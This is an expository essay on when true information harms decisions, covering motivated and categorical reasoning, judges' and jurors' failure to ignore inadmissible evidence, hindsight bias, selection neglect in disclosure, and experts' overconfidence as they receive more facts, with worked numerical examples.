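All of this assumes that people care about their beliefs only as a guide to action. But a patient may distort a diagnosis because the truth is painful. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, model an agent who chooses what to believe, must then act consistently with it, and values comfort as well as results. If the agent can choose any belief, more information never lowers expected utility, which here includes comfort. An agent who can't believe what the evidence has ruled out may be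 worse off with proof of bad news. More information is safe in every such decision only if the set of beliefs the agent can choose from never shrinks as evidence rules out more states. This condition is strange because proof normally leaves people less room to believe what they like.

### People who think in categories

Jakobsen's model describes people who can hold only certain beliefs. They divide the possible probabilities into categories, each with one typical belief, and their prior is one of these typical beliefs. When evidence arrives, they work out which category contains the correct posterior, without needing to calculate it exactly, and adopt that category's typical belief. The model fits someone choosing between a few competing theories, or an investor who reasons about types of stock instead of individual companies.

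Suppose the investor sorts projects by their probability of being good, calling them "poor" below 1/4, "promising" above 7/10 and "uncertain" in between. The investor then replaces that probability with the category's typical belief, which is 1/10 for poor, 1/2 for uncertain and 17/20 for promising. After a "high" on the lenient test, the correct posterior of 3/4 counts as promising, so the investor invests, for an expected payoff of 5. On the finer test, the posterior of 5/8 after "fair" counts as uncertain, so the investor stays out and gets 4.58, the same as the halfway agent. But this investor doesn't always underreact, since a correct posterior of 3/4 becomes a higher belief of 17/20.

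Jakobsen shows when more information never leaves someone like this worse off in a given decision. Among the acts that the person would choose after at least one piece of evidence, they must always choose as a Bayesian would. For the investor to meet this condition, the line between uncertain and promising must move from 7/10 to 3/5, where the better act changes. No further information can then do harm in this decision. Completely overlooking an option does not break the condition, because the person then behaves like a Bayesian with a shorter menu.

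Categories that suit one decision may not suit another. With payoffs of 30 and −20, going in is better when the probability is above 2/5. If a result puts the probability at 0.15, the investor classes the project as poor and rightly stays out. A finer test might split that result into two equally likely ones, with posteriors of 0 and 0.3. The investor classes a project at 0.3 as uncertain, and so goes in and loses 5 on average. Jakobsen finds that such violations are common, because only a special match between categories and payoffs prevents them.

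A person with more categories can still be made worse off by true information. In one of Jakobsen's examples, restated here in terms of weather, a person bets on rain or on a dry day and wins 1 for being right. The prior probability of rain is 4/5. A forecast will move the correct posterior to 2/3 with probability 3/5 and to 1 with probability 2/5. Someone who keeps believing 4/5 unless rain is impossible always bets on rain and wins 0.8 on average. A second person has an extra category for probabilities between 0 and 3/4, with a typical belief of 1/3. When the correct posterior is 2/3, this person believes 1/3, bets on a dry day and wins only a third of the time. Their average is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 without the forecast.

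Moving every belief closer to the correct posterior reduces the most that a person can lose, relative to a Bayesian, across all decisions. But it doesn't guarantee a better result in every decision. Jakobsen shows that this guarantee requires the person to hold each newly added belief only when it is exactly the correct posterior.

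## Why can't people simply ignore true information that harms their decisions?

The investor who overreacts to a weak test and the bettor who misuses the forecast would do better to ignore what they learned. Savage's proof assumes they are free to do so. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Savage links this freedom to "the commonplace that knowledge is not disadvantageous".

Wheeler also points out that the theorem compares options at a single moment, before the signal arrives. At that moment, ignoring the signal is just one of the available plans, such as "choose A whatever the result". A real person has to carry out the plan later, with the signal already in mind. Only people who use information badly need to do this, since ideal Bayesians expect to lose nothing by using the signal. To ignore information successfully, they must know which information will mislead them, keep it from affecting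 how they think, and correct by the right amount if it already has.

### What ignoring demands

Knowing what to ignore is hard. To see that a "high" on the weak test should be ignored, the overreacting investor would have to know that a belief of 5/8 is too high. But an investor who knew that could lower the belief and would have no reason to ignore the result. Even someone who updates perfectly can't tell which results are misleading, because a "high" from a bad project looks the same as a "high" from a good one.

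Even when people know that a piece of information harms their decisions, it may still change how they understand everything else. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reprints a paragraph from a 1972 psychology experiment about sorting things into groups, going elsewhere if there are no facilities, and not doing too many at once. The paragraph makes little sense until readers learn that its title is "washing clothes", and after that nobody can read it the way they did before.

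Trying not to think about something can also make it harder to avoid. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute. They also thought of it more often afterwards, when they no longer had to suppress it. *Ironic processes of mental control* (Wegner, 1994) explains this with two mental processes. One looks for other things to think about, while the other checks for the unwanted thought and so keeps it within reach. The first takes more mental capacity, so when a person is tired or busy, the second can bring the unwanted thought to mind.

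To correct for information they have already learned, people must estimate how far it has moved their judgment. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) used the term "mental contamination" for unconscious or uncontrollable processing that leads to unwanted judgments. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes their survey of studies in which researchers warned people about such an influence. Some warnings removed the effect, some did nothing, and others made people correct too little or too much. For example, people with kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder. When they realise that they are thinking of kindness for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would.

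An investor who corrects too little loses money by going into bad projects, and one who corrects too much loses money by staying out of good ones. These losses add up even though the errors are in opposite directions. Econlib remarks that an economist might take this mixture of overcorrection and undercorrection as evidence of rationality, presumably because the errors themselves could average out.

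### Judges who exclude a fact and then use it

Courts often ask people to ignore true information, so they are a good place to test whether people can. Wistrich and colleagues gave written cases to 265 American trial judges at five training conferences. The groups averaged between 7 and 14 years on the bench. For each case, some judges saw only the admissible evidence, and others also saw a fact that the law required them to disregard. Where the judges had to rule on admissibility, the last column below includes only those who ruled the fact inadmissible.

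| Fact to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff had demanded $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
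| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the defendant gave under a promise not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In the first six rows, the judges failed to ignore the fact, though the evidence is weaker in two of them. The effect of the fraud conviction was only marginally significant, and the sentencing comparison included only 25 judges. Still, all 12 who hadn't seen the defendant's disclosures gave the minimum sentence, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen them and ruled them inadmissible.

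The judges may have been able to ignore these facts but preferred what they saw as a just result. This is plausible for the private admission, where the plaintiff told his lawyer he had never asked for the film credit he was now suing over, but less so for the settlement demands. As Wistrich and colleagues argue, it is hard to see what sense of justice would lead a judge to more than halve the damages for a lost arm because the victim had offered to settle cheaply.

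These experiments test whether people can ignore a fact, not whether the fact made their decisions less accurate. The law excludes some evidence because it tends to mislead, and other evidence for different reasons, such as protecting a client's ability to speak freely to a lawyer. The private admission was the best evidence in its case, so a judge who used it was probably closer to the truth.

Jurors also have trouble ignoring information. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to disregard it did not remove the effect.

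Sometimes telling people to ignore information increases its effect. In an early experiment with 30 mock juries, the average award to an injured passenger was $33,000 when jurors heard that the driver was uninsured and $37,000 when they heard that he was insured. When they heard that he was insured and the judge told them to disregard it, the average was $46,000. Wistrich and colleagues found that some later studies replicated this effect and others didn't, so telling people to ignore something can backfire but doesn't regularly do so.

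### Knowing how things turned out

People find it especially hard to set aside the outcome of an event. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical and clinical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than those who weren't. They were mostly unaware of the effect, and they overestimated how likely they would have thought the ending was if they hadn't been told. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In the large literature that followed, Wistrich and colleagues found evidence of it in virtually every study, though a handful reported differences too small to be significant.

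Hindsight bias affects judgments of blame. In an experiment that Temple Law School describes, people decided whether a city should pay someone to tend a bridge that might cause a flood. Before any flood, 24% thought it should. Among people who knew a flood had happened, 56.9% thought the city should have done so. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a similar effect among 84 German judges, who read a case either with or without its outcome.

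Some of this shift may be correct. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand. A bridge that has caused a flood is more likely to be dangerous, just as a project that tests "high" is more likely to be good. A juror who knows nothing else about the bridge should therefore raise their estimate of the risk. This argument doesn't justify the shift when Fischhoff's participants had to say what they would have thought without knowing the outcome.

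The same problem affects people who need to predict what others believe. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave students companies' actual earnings and asked them to estimate what people without those figures had forecast. The students' estimates leaned towards the real earnings, a bias the economists called the curse of knowledge. Trading in an experimental market reduced the bias by only about half, even though the students could earn more by ignoring what they knew.

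### When people do set information aside

The last two rows of the judges' table show hardly any effect. Knowing that a search had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon made judges little more likely to rule that the police had good grounds for the search. A detailed confession did not noticeably raise the conviction rate either. These samples were small, and the search experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

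*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), a larger study of rulings on searches, reports three experiments with 900 judges. The judges again ruled similarly whether or not they knew the outcome of the search. But knowing it distorted their estimates of how likely the search had been to find something, so the information affected their thinking even though it had little effect on their rulings.

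Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges decide such cases by rules of thumb. A judge who never accepts an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs will rule the same way whatever the search found. This would also explain why hindsight affected the German judges, since negligence depends on how foreseeable the harm was, and hindsight distorts that estimate. Wistrich and colleagues also note that the two decisions the judges got right were more open to appeal than the others. Their data can't separate these explanations.

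Mock jurors are better at ignoring information when they have a reason to think it is worthless. In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a weak murder case, and 24% convicted. Adding a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself raised this to 79%. When the judge excluded the call because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted. When the judge excluded it because the recording was inaudible, 24% convicted, the same as without the call.

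An experiment outside the courtroom found the same pattern. Students rated a teaching assistant's niceness at 9.33 out of 10 on average, but at 6.58 if someone had told them something bad about her. The average was 6.71 if that person then said they shouldn't have passed it on, and 8.09 if they said instead that they had been thinking of someone else. Correcting the information therefore removed much of its effect, while asking students to disregard it removed almost none.

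Misleading truths are hard to ignore. The most effective way to get people to disregard something is to convince them that it is false or unreliable, and they have no honest reason to believe that about a true statement.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people usually can ignore information but often don't want to. When they ran a task like Fischhoff's, about 70% of participants thought that using the correct answer would make their estimates of other people's answers more accurate. In another study, they asked participants whether they would use the answer if they had it, then gave it to a random half. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias. They repeated the phone-call experiment with 571 people, and fewer voted guilty when the judge explained the consequences of allowing warrantless searches.

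Marks and Arkes (2010) report eight experiments in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*. Participants could disregard obscure facts they had just read about the War of 1812, but could not disregard more familiar facts about the Revolutionary War. With the familiar facts, they had more trouble telling what they had just read from what they already knew. Marks and Arkes tested whether motivation could explain the difference and rejected that explanation.

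Both findings could be right, since a person who wants to ignore something still has to be able to identify it. Whether people can't or won't ignore a misleading fact makes little difference to Savage's premise, because the fact can harm their decisions either way, but it does affect what might help. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested a package aimed at both motivation and belief. It gave mock jurors grounds for suspicion and a substantive reason to disregard the evidence, asked them to commit to doing so, and had them advise future jurors. In two randomised trials, jurors who received the whole package convicted less often than those who heard only the standard instruction.

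### Refusing to hear anything

If people can't ignore only the information that would mislead them, they can still refuse all of it. Let G be the probability that a piece of information is useful times its average gain, and let L be the probability that it is misleading times its average loss. Both are relative to what the person would get by acting on what they already know.

- Ignoring only the misleading truths is worth G.
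- Listening to everything is worth G − L.
- Refusing everything is worth 0.

Refusing is therefore better than listening whenever L is greater than G. This is never true for an ideal Bayesian, judged by the agent's own prior. But with the weak test, the overreacting investor gains 10 from good projects and loses 7/18 × 30, or about 11.7, on bad ones, so the investor would do better to refuse the test.

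If a receiver can't tell useful truths from misleading ones, discarding half of what they hear at random halves both G and L, and so halves the total. They should therefore keep everything when the total is positive and nothing when it is negative.

Even a modest ability to tell misleading results from useful ones can change this. Suppose the overreacting investor ignores 40% of the misleading results but also mistakenly ignores 20% of the useful ones. The gain falls to 8 and the loss to 7, so listening is now worth 1, which is better than refusing.

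Also, people can refuse information only before they receive it. Some judges who heard the plaintiff's private admission wrote that they would withdraw from the case, and one added a "recuse self" box to the questionnaire and ticked it. A judge who has heard the admission can pass the case to someone who hasn't. Blinding procedures achieve the same result in advance by keeping such information from the decision maker.

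People do sometimes consciously choose not to seek or use information. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance in *Homo Ignorans* (2016). People may do it to avoid distress or regret, to keep a surprise, to stay impartial or to gain an advantage over others. Someone may decline a genetic test for an incurable disease because they don't want to live with the answer, even if knowing it would never lead them to a worse decision.

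The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) studied a case in which refusing information does protect the decision. Their agent is a Bayesian with a self-control problem, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose someone can smoke tomorrow, for an immediate pleasure of 10 and a later harm that is equally likely to be 15 or 30. This person counts anything in the future at half its value. Today the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so smoking looks worthwhile only if the harm is below 10. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, so the person will smoke if the expected harm is below 20.

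Without further information, the person expects a harm of 22.5 and won't smoke. If they learn that the harm is 30, they still won't. But if they learn that it is 15, they will smoke, and the harm will exceed the pleasure by 5. Today they count that as a loss of 2.5, because the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future. As they judge it today, the information makes them worse off by 1.25 on average and never helps, so they should refuse it. If the harm could also be as low as 5, smoking would sometimes be the right choice, and they would have to weigh the gain from learning this against the loss.

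Unlike the investor, this person knows in advance which truth would leave them worse off, but they still can't arrange to hear only the other one. If a friend promised to speak up only when the harm was 30, the person would infer from the friend's silence that it was 15.

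## Do people correct for the evidence they are not shown?

The smoker can learn from the friend's silence because the smoker knows when the friend would have spoken. An ideal Bayesian treats every message this way, asking how likely the sender was to send exactly that message in each state of the world. That likelihood depends on the facts and on how the sender chooses which of them to report.

Suppose the seller of a project runs the lenient test three times and shows the investor only the "high" results. A good project always gives three "highs", while a bad one gives at least one 19 times in 27 and all three only once in 27. Investing yields 20 if the project is good and −30 if it is bad, and staying out yields 0. An investor who knows the test was run three times invests only after seeing three "highs" and gains about 9.4 on average. An investor who assumes the results shown are the only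 ones invests after any "high" and loses about 0.6 on average, even though every result shown was true. The second investor is showing selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one was shown as if it were all the evidence or a random sample of it.

### Why silence should give a sender away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that hiding bad news fails against an ideal receiver. Suppose a seller's goods have a grade from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect the grade to be. The seller can prove the grade at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie.

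If every seller said nothing, buyers would pay the average, 5.5, so sellers with a grade of 6 or more would do better by proving their grade. Once they do, buyers infer that a silent seller has a grade from 1 to 5 and pay the average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 prove theirs as well. Buyers then pay silent sellers only 2, the average of the grades from 1 to 3, so sellers with a 3 reveal their grade, and then those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing theirs, and buyers can work out every grade. Economists call this process unravelling.

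The argument works only if buyers know that the seller knows the grade, can prove it for free and wants a high price, and if they follow the chain of reasoning to its end. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the information senders withheld.

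Trusting buyers stop the unravelling early. Suppose half the buyers are trusting, treat silence as uninformative and pay 5.5, while the other half are sceptical and work out what silence means. Sellers with grades 1, 2 and 3 now stay silent, because sceptical buyers pay 2 and trusting buyers pay 5.5, for an average of 3.75. A seller with a 4 still does better by proving it.

If nobody could prove a grade, trusting buyers would overpay for poor goods and underpay for good ones, breaking even on average. With disclosure, they pay full value for goods graded 4 or above, but they still pay 5.5 for goods with undisclosed grades, which are worth 2 on average. They lose 3.5 on three purchases in ten, an average of 1.05 per purchase. They are worse off because true information about the better goods raised their average price.

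Treating silence as no news is less dangerous if prices and payoffs are fixed and the sender has only one fact to show or hide. If the sender hides it, the receiver does what they would have done anyway and only misses a chance to do better. The danger is greater when the sender has several facts and the receiver draws conclusions from the ones shown, as the second investor did with the three tests.

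### One side of a lawsuit

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people neglect missing evidence even when told that some is missing. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest.

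For each dispute, some students read only a neutral summary. Others also read the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's arguments or both. The arguments added no facts and were easy to predict from the summary. The students who read both sides voted as jurors. Everyone estimated how many of 20 such jurors had favoured the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The instructions repeatedly reminded the students who had not read both sides that the jurors had.

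| What students read | Average estimate of votes for the plaintiff | Average width of range | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Summary and plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Summary and defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Summary and both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students leaned towards the side they had read. In all six disputes, those who read the plaintiff's side gave higher estimates than those who read the defendant's. Students who read only one side also gave narrower ranges than those who read both. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess what the other side would argue as well as how jurors would respond. The difference in width was small, less than one vote, but statistically reliable.

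One-sided reading did less harm to accuracy. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate than those who read both sides, but students who read only the defendant's arguments were just as accurate. The defendant's group may have been lucky in the direction of their bias, since even students who read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by 9 percentage points, and a pull towards the defendant offset this error. The average error was 20 points across the two one-sided groups and 21 points for students who read no arguments. Reading one side was therefore no worse for accuracy than reading neither, although the students were somewhat overconfident in their answers.

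The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. It was also larger in a version with 203 students, who watched actors play the lawyers in two of the disputes, with each side arguing for nearly four minutes. On average, students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who saw both lawyers predicted 9.9, and those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7. Students who saw one side again gave narrower ranges. They were also slightly less accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

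In another experiment, asking people about the arguments they had not seen reduced the bias. 149 Stanford students each read one side of two disputes and predicted the votes for the plaintiff. Before predicting, half of them rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Among students who skipped this rating, those who read the plaintiff's side predicted 7.1 more votes for the plaintiff than those who read the defendant's side. The rating reduced this gap to 2.7 votes.

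The students who answered the question rated the unseen side only slightly weaker, at 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from failing to consider the other side, rather than from thinking it is weak. Most of these students also knew that missing evidence should lower their confidence, as 60% said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides.

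### Averaging what is on the screen

It is hard to say exactly how far each student should have corrected, because a student can't calculate how a jury will vote. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a task with a correct answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining draws on the side the participant chose. If there were fewer than three, it added draws from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

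Suppose a participant who guessed "above" sees 130, 150, 110 and 110. The two hidden draws must be below 100, so each is 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. The correct estimate is therefore (130 + 150 + 110 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6, or about 107. Someone who averages only the visible numbers will say 125.

In one of the actual tasks, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130, but the correct estimate was 110. A control group also saw a 70 in place of each hidden draw, and their median answer was 110. The median was 120 among participants who had to remember the hidden draws for themselves. Over all eight tasks, expected earnings were €10.32 in the control group and €6.33 in the other group. Another group first did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each, but this didn't reduce their neglect of the hidden draws.

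Many of Enke's 224 participants either corrected for the missing evidence or ignored it, so a median halfway between the two answers doesn't mean that most people correct partway. About 74 were roughly correct, and 51, nearly a quarter, averaged only what they could see. The rest fell in between or answered inconsistently. Only about half of all participants used one approach in enough tasks to count as consistent, but 87% of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all.

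Most participants could do the arithmetic they needed, as almost 80% of those asked correctly gave the average of numbers drawn only from above 100 or only from below it. Three variations on the task suggest that many people did not think of the hidden draws.

- In one, the computer hid four of eight draws at random, so there was no selection to correct for. The best estimate counts each hidden draw as 100, but a similar share of participants again averaged the visible numbers.
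- In another, every hidden draw was a 70, which made the correction equally easy for everyone. Some participants saw only 130s above 100, while others saw awkward numbers such as 104 and 148. The awkward numbers increased neglect by about a quarter of the distance between the correct estimate and the visible average. Using six draws in place of two had a similar effect.
- In the third, a line on the screen reminded participants to pay attention to the draws they couldn't see. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the visible average, this lowered the average answer from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

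The effect of awkward numbers is the most troubling of these results for a receiver, because only the visible numbers were difficult. Participants who had to work harder on the visible evidence paid less attention to what was missing, though they spent longer on the task. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the estimates of two others who had the same information, and most kept their own, so there is little reason to expect that comparing notes would have helped them notice the problem.

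### Learning from other people's investments

A record can be selective even when nobody means to mislead. People deciding whether to start a business can look at businesses that others started, but they can't see how the rejected ideas would have turned out. Barron, Huck and Jehiel built this problem into an investment game in *Everyday econometricians* (2023). A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so investing makes money on average only if the chance of success is above about 29%.

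The investor sees only one of the dice before deciding. The chance of success is 15% if that die shows a 6, 28% if it shows an 8 and 36% if it shows a 9. An ideal Bayesian who doesn't mind risk therefore invests only on a 9 or a 10.

Participants knew how the dice worked, but they also saw how earlier projects had turned out for other people, grouped by the number on the participant's own die. This record included only projects the others had invested in, usually because a different die showed a high number. If the others invested when that die showed a 6 or higher, about 30% of the recorded projects where the participant's die showed a 6 succeeded. That is twice the true rate, and just high enough to make investing look worthwhile.

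An investor who trusts such a record will invest on a 6 or higher. This loses about 0.7 cents per project on average, while investing only on a 9 or a 10 gains about 7.5 cents. Showing an accurate list of past results to an investor who already knows the rules of the dice can therefore turn a profit into a loss.

The 192 participants didn't go that far on average, but the selective record made them invest more. By the last five rounds, those who saw the results of every project, including the rejected ones, chose to invest on 28% of the possible die numbers, compared with 36% for those who saw only the projects that others had invested in.

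In a third group, a computer that saw all three dice and invested only in successes replaced one of the people supplying results. Participants in this group invested on 42% of numbers, and they made worse decisions because they were learning from a better investor. When everyone saw the same die, the bias disappeared. The others' choices then depended on the number that the participant also saw, so the record was not selective among projects with that number.

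A second experiment, run online, separated people's beliefs from their willingness to take risks. Participants used the dice and a selective record to decide when to invest. They also made the same choice twice more, once with the true chances written out and once with the inflated chances from the record written out. With the record, 83% invested more than they did with the true chances, and 54% invested exactly as much as with the inflated ones. Barron and colleagues classed only 3% as exact Bayesians, who invested less with the true chances than with the inflated ones and invested that same lower amount with the record.

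These figures probably overstate selection neglect, because people also invested too much in this version when they had no record. But in a version where a total of 17 was enough for success, people's investment without a record was closer to their investment when told the true chances. With a record, 82% still invested more than when told the true chances.

Simplifying the game to two dice reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Barron and colleagues tried asking leading questions before the decision and showing how many projects past investors had chosen, but neither prompt reduced the bias.

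This seems to conflict with the result in Enke's task, where a reminder halved neglect. That reminder probably helped because it gave participants nearly everything they needed, since anyone who remembered a hidden draw could count it as 70. But someone who remembers the missing projects in the investment game still has to work out the chances for three dice. The question that helped Brenner's students also asked for a judgment they could make, about how strong the other side was likely to be.

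### Knowing the rule

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports a case in which people did correct for selection. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each back before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many red balls were in the urn.

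An urn with 40 red balls will give about 20 red and 30 blue draws over the ten rounds. The participant will see all the red draws but only about three of the blue ones, so about 87% of the visible balls will be red. A participant who knows the rule can ignore that figure and divide the 20 red draws by all 50 draws.

Each of three groups had 62 students. If the students had guessed without bias, they would have chosen 60 red balls about a third of the time.

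| What students knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Students who won the prize for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 38.7% |

Students who knew the rule still made mistakes, but they didn't systematically overestimate the number of red balls. Enke's participants also knew the rule, yet many neglected the hidden draws. The difference may be due to how hard the correction was. The students could see every red ball and needed only one division, while Enke's participants had to estimate the numbers they couldn't see.

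Simply warning students that some draws were hidden did not reliably change their guesses or make them more cautious. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose from round to round. Yet students without the rule kept seeing samples that were nearly all red, even though they knew that no urn had more than 60 red balls. Students trained in statistics did no better. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking followed the visible proportions more consistently, so they were more likely to overestimate.

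López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people assume a sample is random when they don't know how someone selected it, because this makes the problem manageable. They argue that this can be compatible with Bayesian updating, since Bayes' rule doesn't specify what a person should initially believe about an unknown selection rule. This assumption explains the guesses better than the rising confidence, because the samples became harder to reconcile with random selection over the rounds.

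Receivers outside the laboratory rarely know the sender's exact rule for what to disclose, so even an ideal Bayesian has to guess at it. Suppose the investor sees a single "high" from the seller's lenient test. If the seller ran the test once, the posterior for a good project is 3/4. If the seller ran it three times and hid two "lows", the posterior is 0, because a good project never tests "low". An investor who thought one run and three runs were equally likely before seeing the result should arrive at 9/16, which is below the threshold of 3/5, and stay out.

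The investor couldn't work out how likely each story is from a warning that some results may be missing. The full record would be enough, and an opponent with a reason to produce the missing results might also help. Unravelling doesn't solve the problem, because silence is bad news only if the receiver knows that the sender has something to disclose. The same uncertainty arises when an AI system chooses which facts to report. It also hurts honest senders, since a seller who ran the test once and reported everything still loses the sale.

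## Does more information about a case make experts more accurate or only more confident?

In several experiments, experts who learned more about a case became much more confident in their answers but hardly more accurate. In a few experiments, an extra fact made people less accurate. So if a receiver suspects that a sender is hiding something and asks for the whole file, reading more of it may not improve their judgment, even if the file is complete and true.

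### What confidence should match

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so the forecasts they make with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, since someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the coin. Researchers often measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

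An ideal Bayesian with the right prior stays calibrated as information arrives. Before the lenient test, the investor can only guess whether the project is good and is right half the time. After "high", the investor is 75% sure that the project is good, and after "low", 100% sure that it is bad. The test returns "high" two-thirds of the time, so average confidence is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/6, and the investor is right in 5/6 of cases. Someone whose confidence rises more than their accuracy is overestimating how much the information helps them.

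Confidence matters because people use it to decide whether to act, wait or get a second opinion. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, found that physicians who were confident in their first diagnosis searched for less information, evaluated it with more bias, considered fewer alternatives and changed their diagnosis less often.

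This is a problem when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants diagnosed seven cases. 70% were right on the easiest case and 35% on the hardest, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 on the easiest to 6.3 on the hardest.

### The same case with more information

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the life history of a young man called Joseph Kidd in four instalments. The group consisted of eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd, each with five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right.

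| Instalments read | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed since the last instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% | – |
| 2 | 23% | 39% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 28% | 46% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 28% | 53% | 8.1 |

Overconfidence grew from 7 percentage points to 25. The clinical psychologists did no better than the students.

Slovic described a similar study in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to investment researchers. The blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reprints the passage. Eight expert horse-race handicappers saw a list of 88 facts from a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse would carry. Each expert chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they most wanted, then predicted races with each amount. According to *Additional information*, they picked the winner about 17% of the time with five facts, in races where a random guess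 would be right 10% of the time. On average they did no better with 40 facts, but all eight became more confident. They were also less consistent with more facts when they judged the same race twice.

Slovic warned that the flat average was somewhat misleading, because with more facts three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer later used the study as a lesson for intelligence analysts. *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012) quotes his account from a chapter called "Do You Really Need More Information".

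Tsai, Klayman and Hastie's *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008) reports three studies in which more information raised confidence more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them. People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They first saw six statistics for each team, then six more at a time until they had seen 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

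Whether the extra statistics would help or harm such a person depends on the decision. Suppose a bet on the predicted winner pays 1 if the prediction is right and costs 3 if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Someone with the average confidence would decline the bet after six statistics and accept it after 30. With an accuracy of 67%, their average return would be 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 3 = −0.32, compared with 0 for declining. But if a wrong prediction cost only 1, they would take the bet either way, and the extra statistics would raise their average return from 0.26 to 0.34.

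### A fact that lowers accuracy

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) found in *The illusion of knowledge* that a true and seemingly useful fact could make predictions worse. In four experiments, participants predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names.

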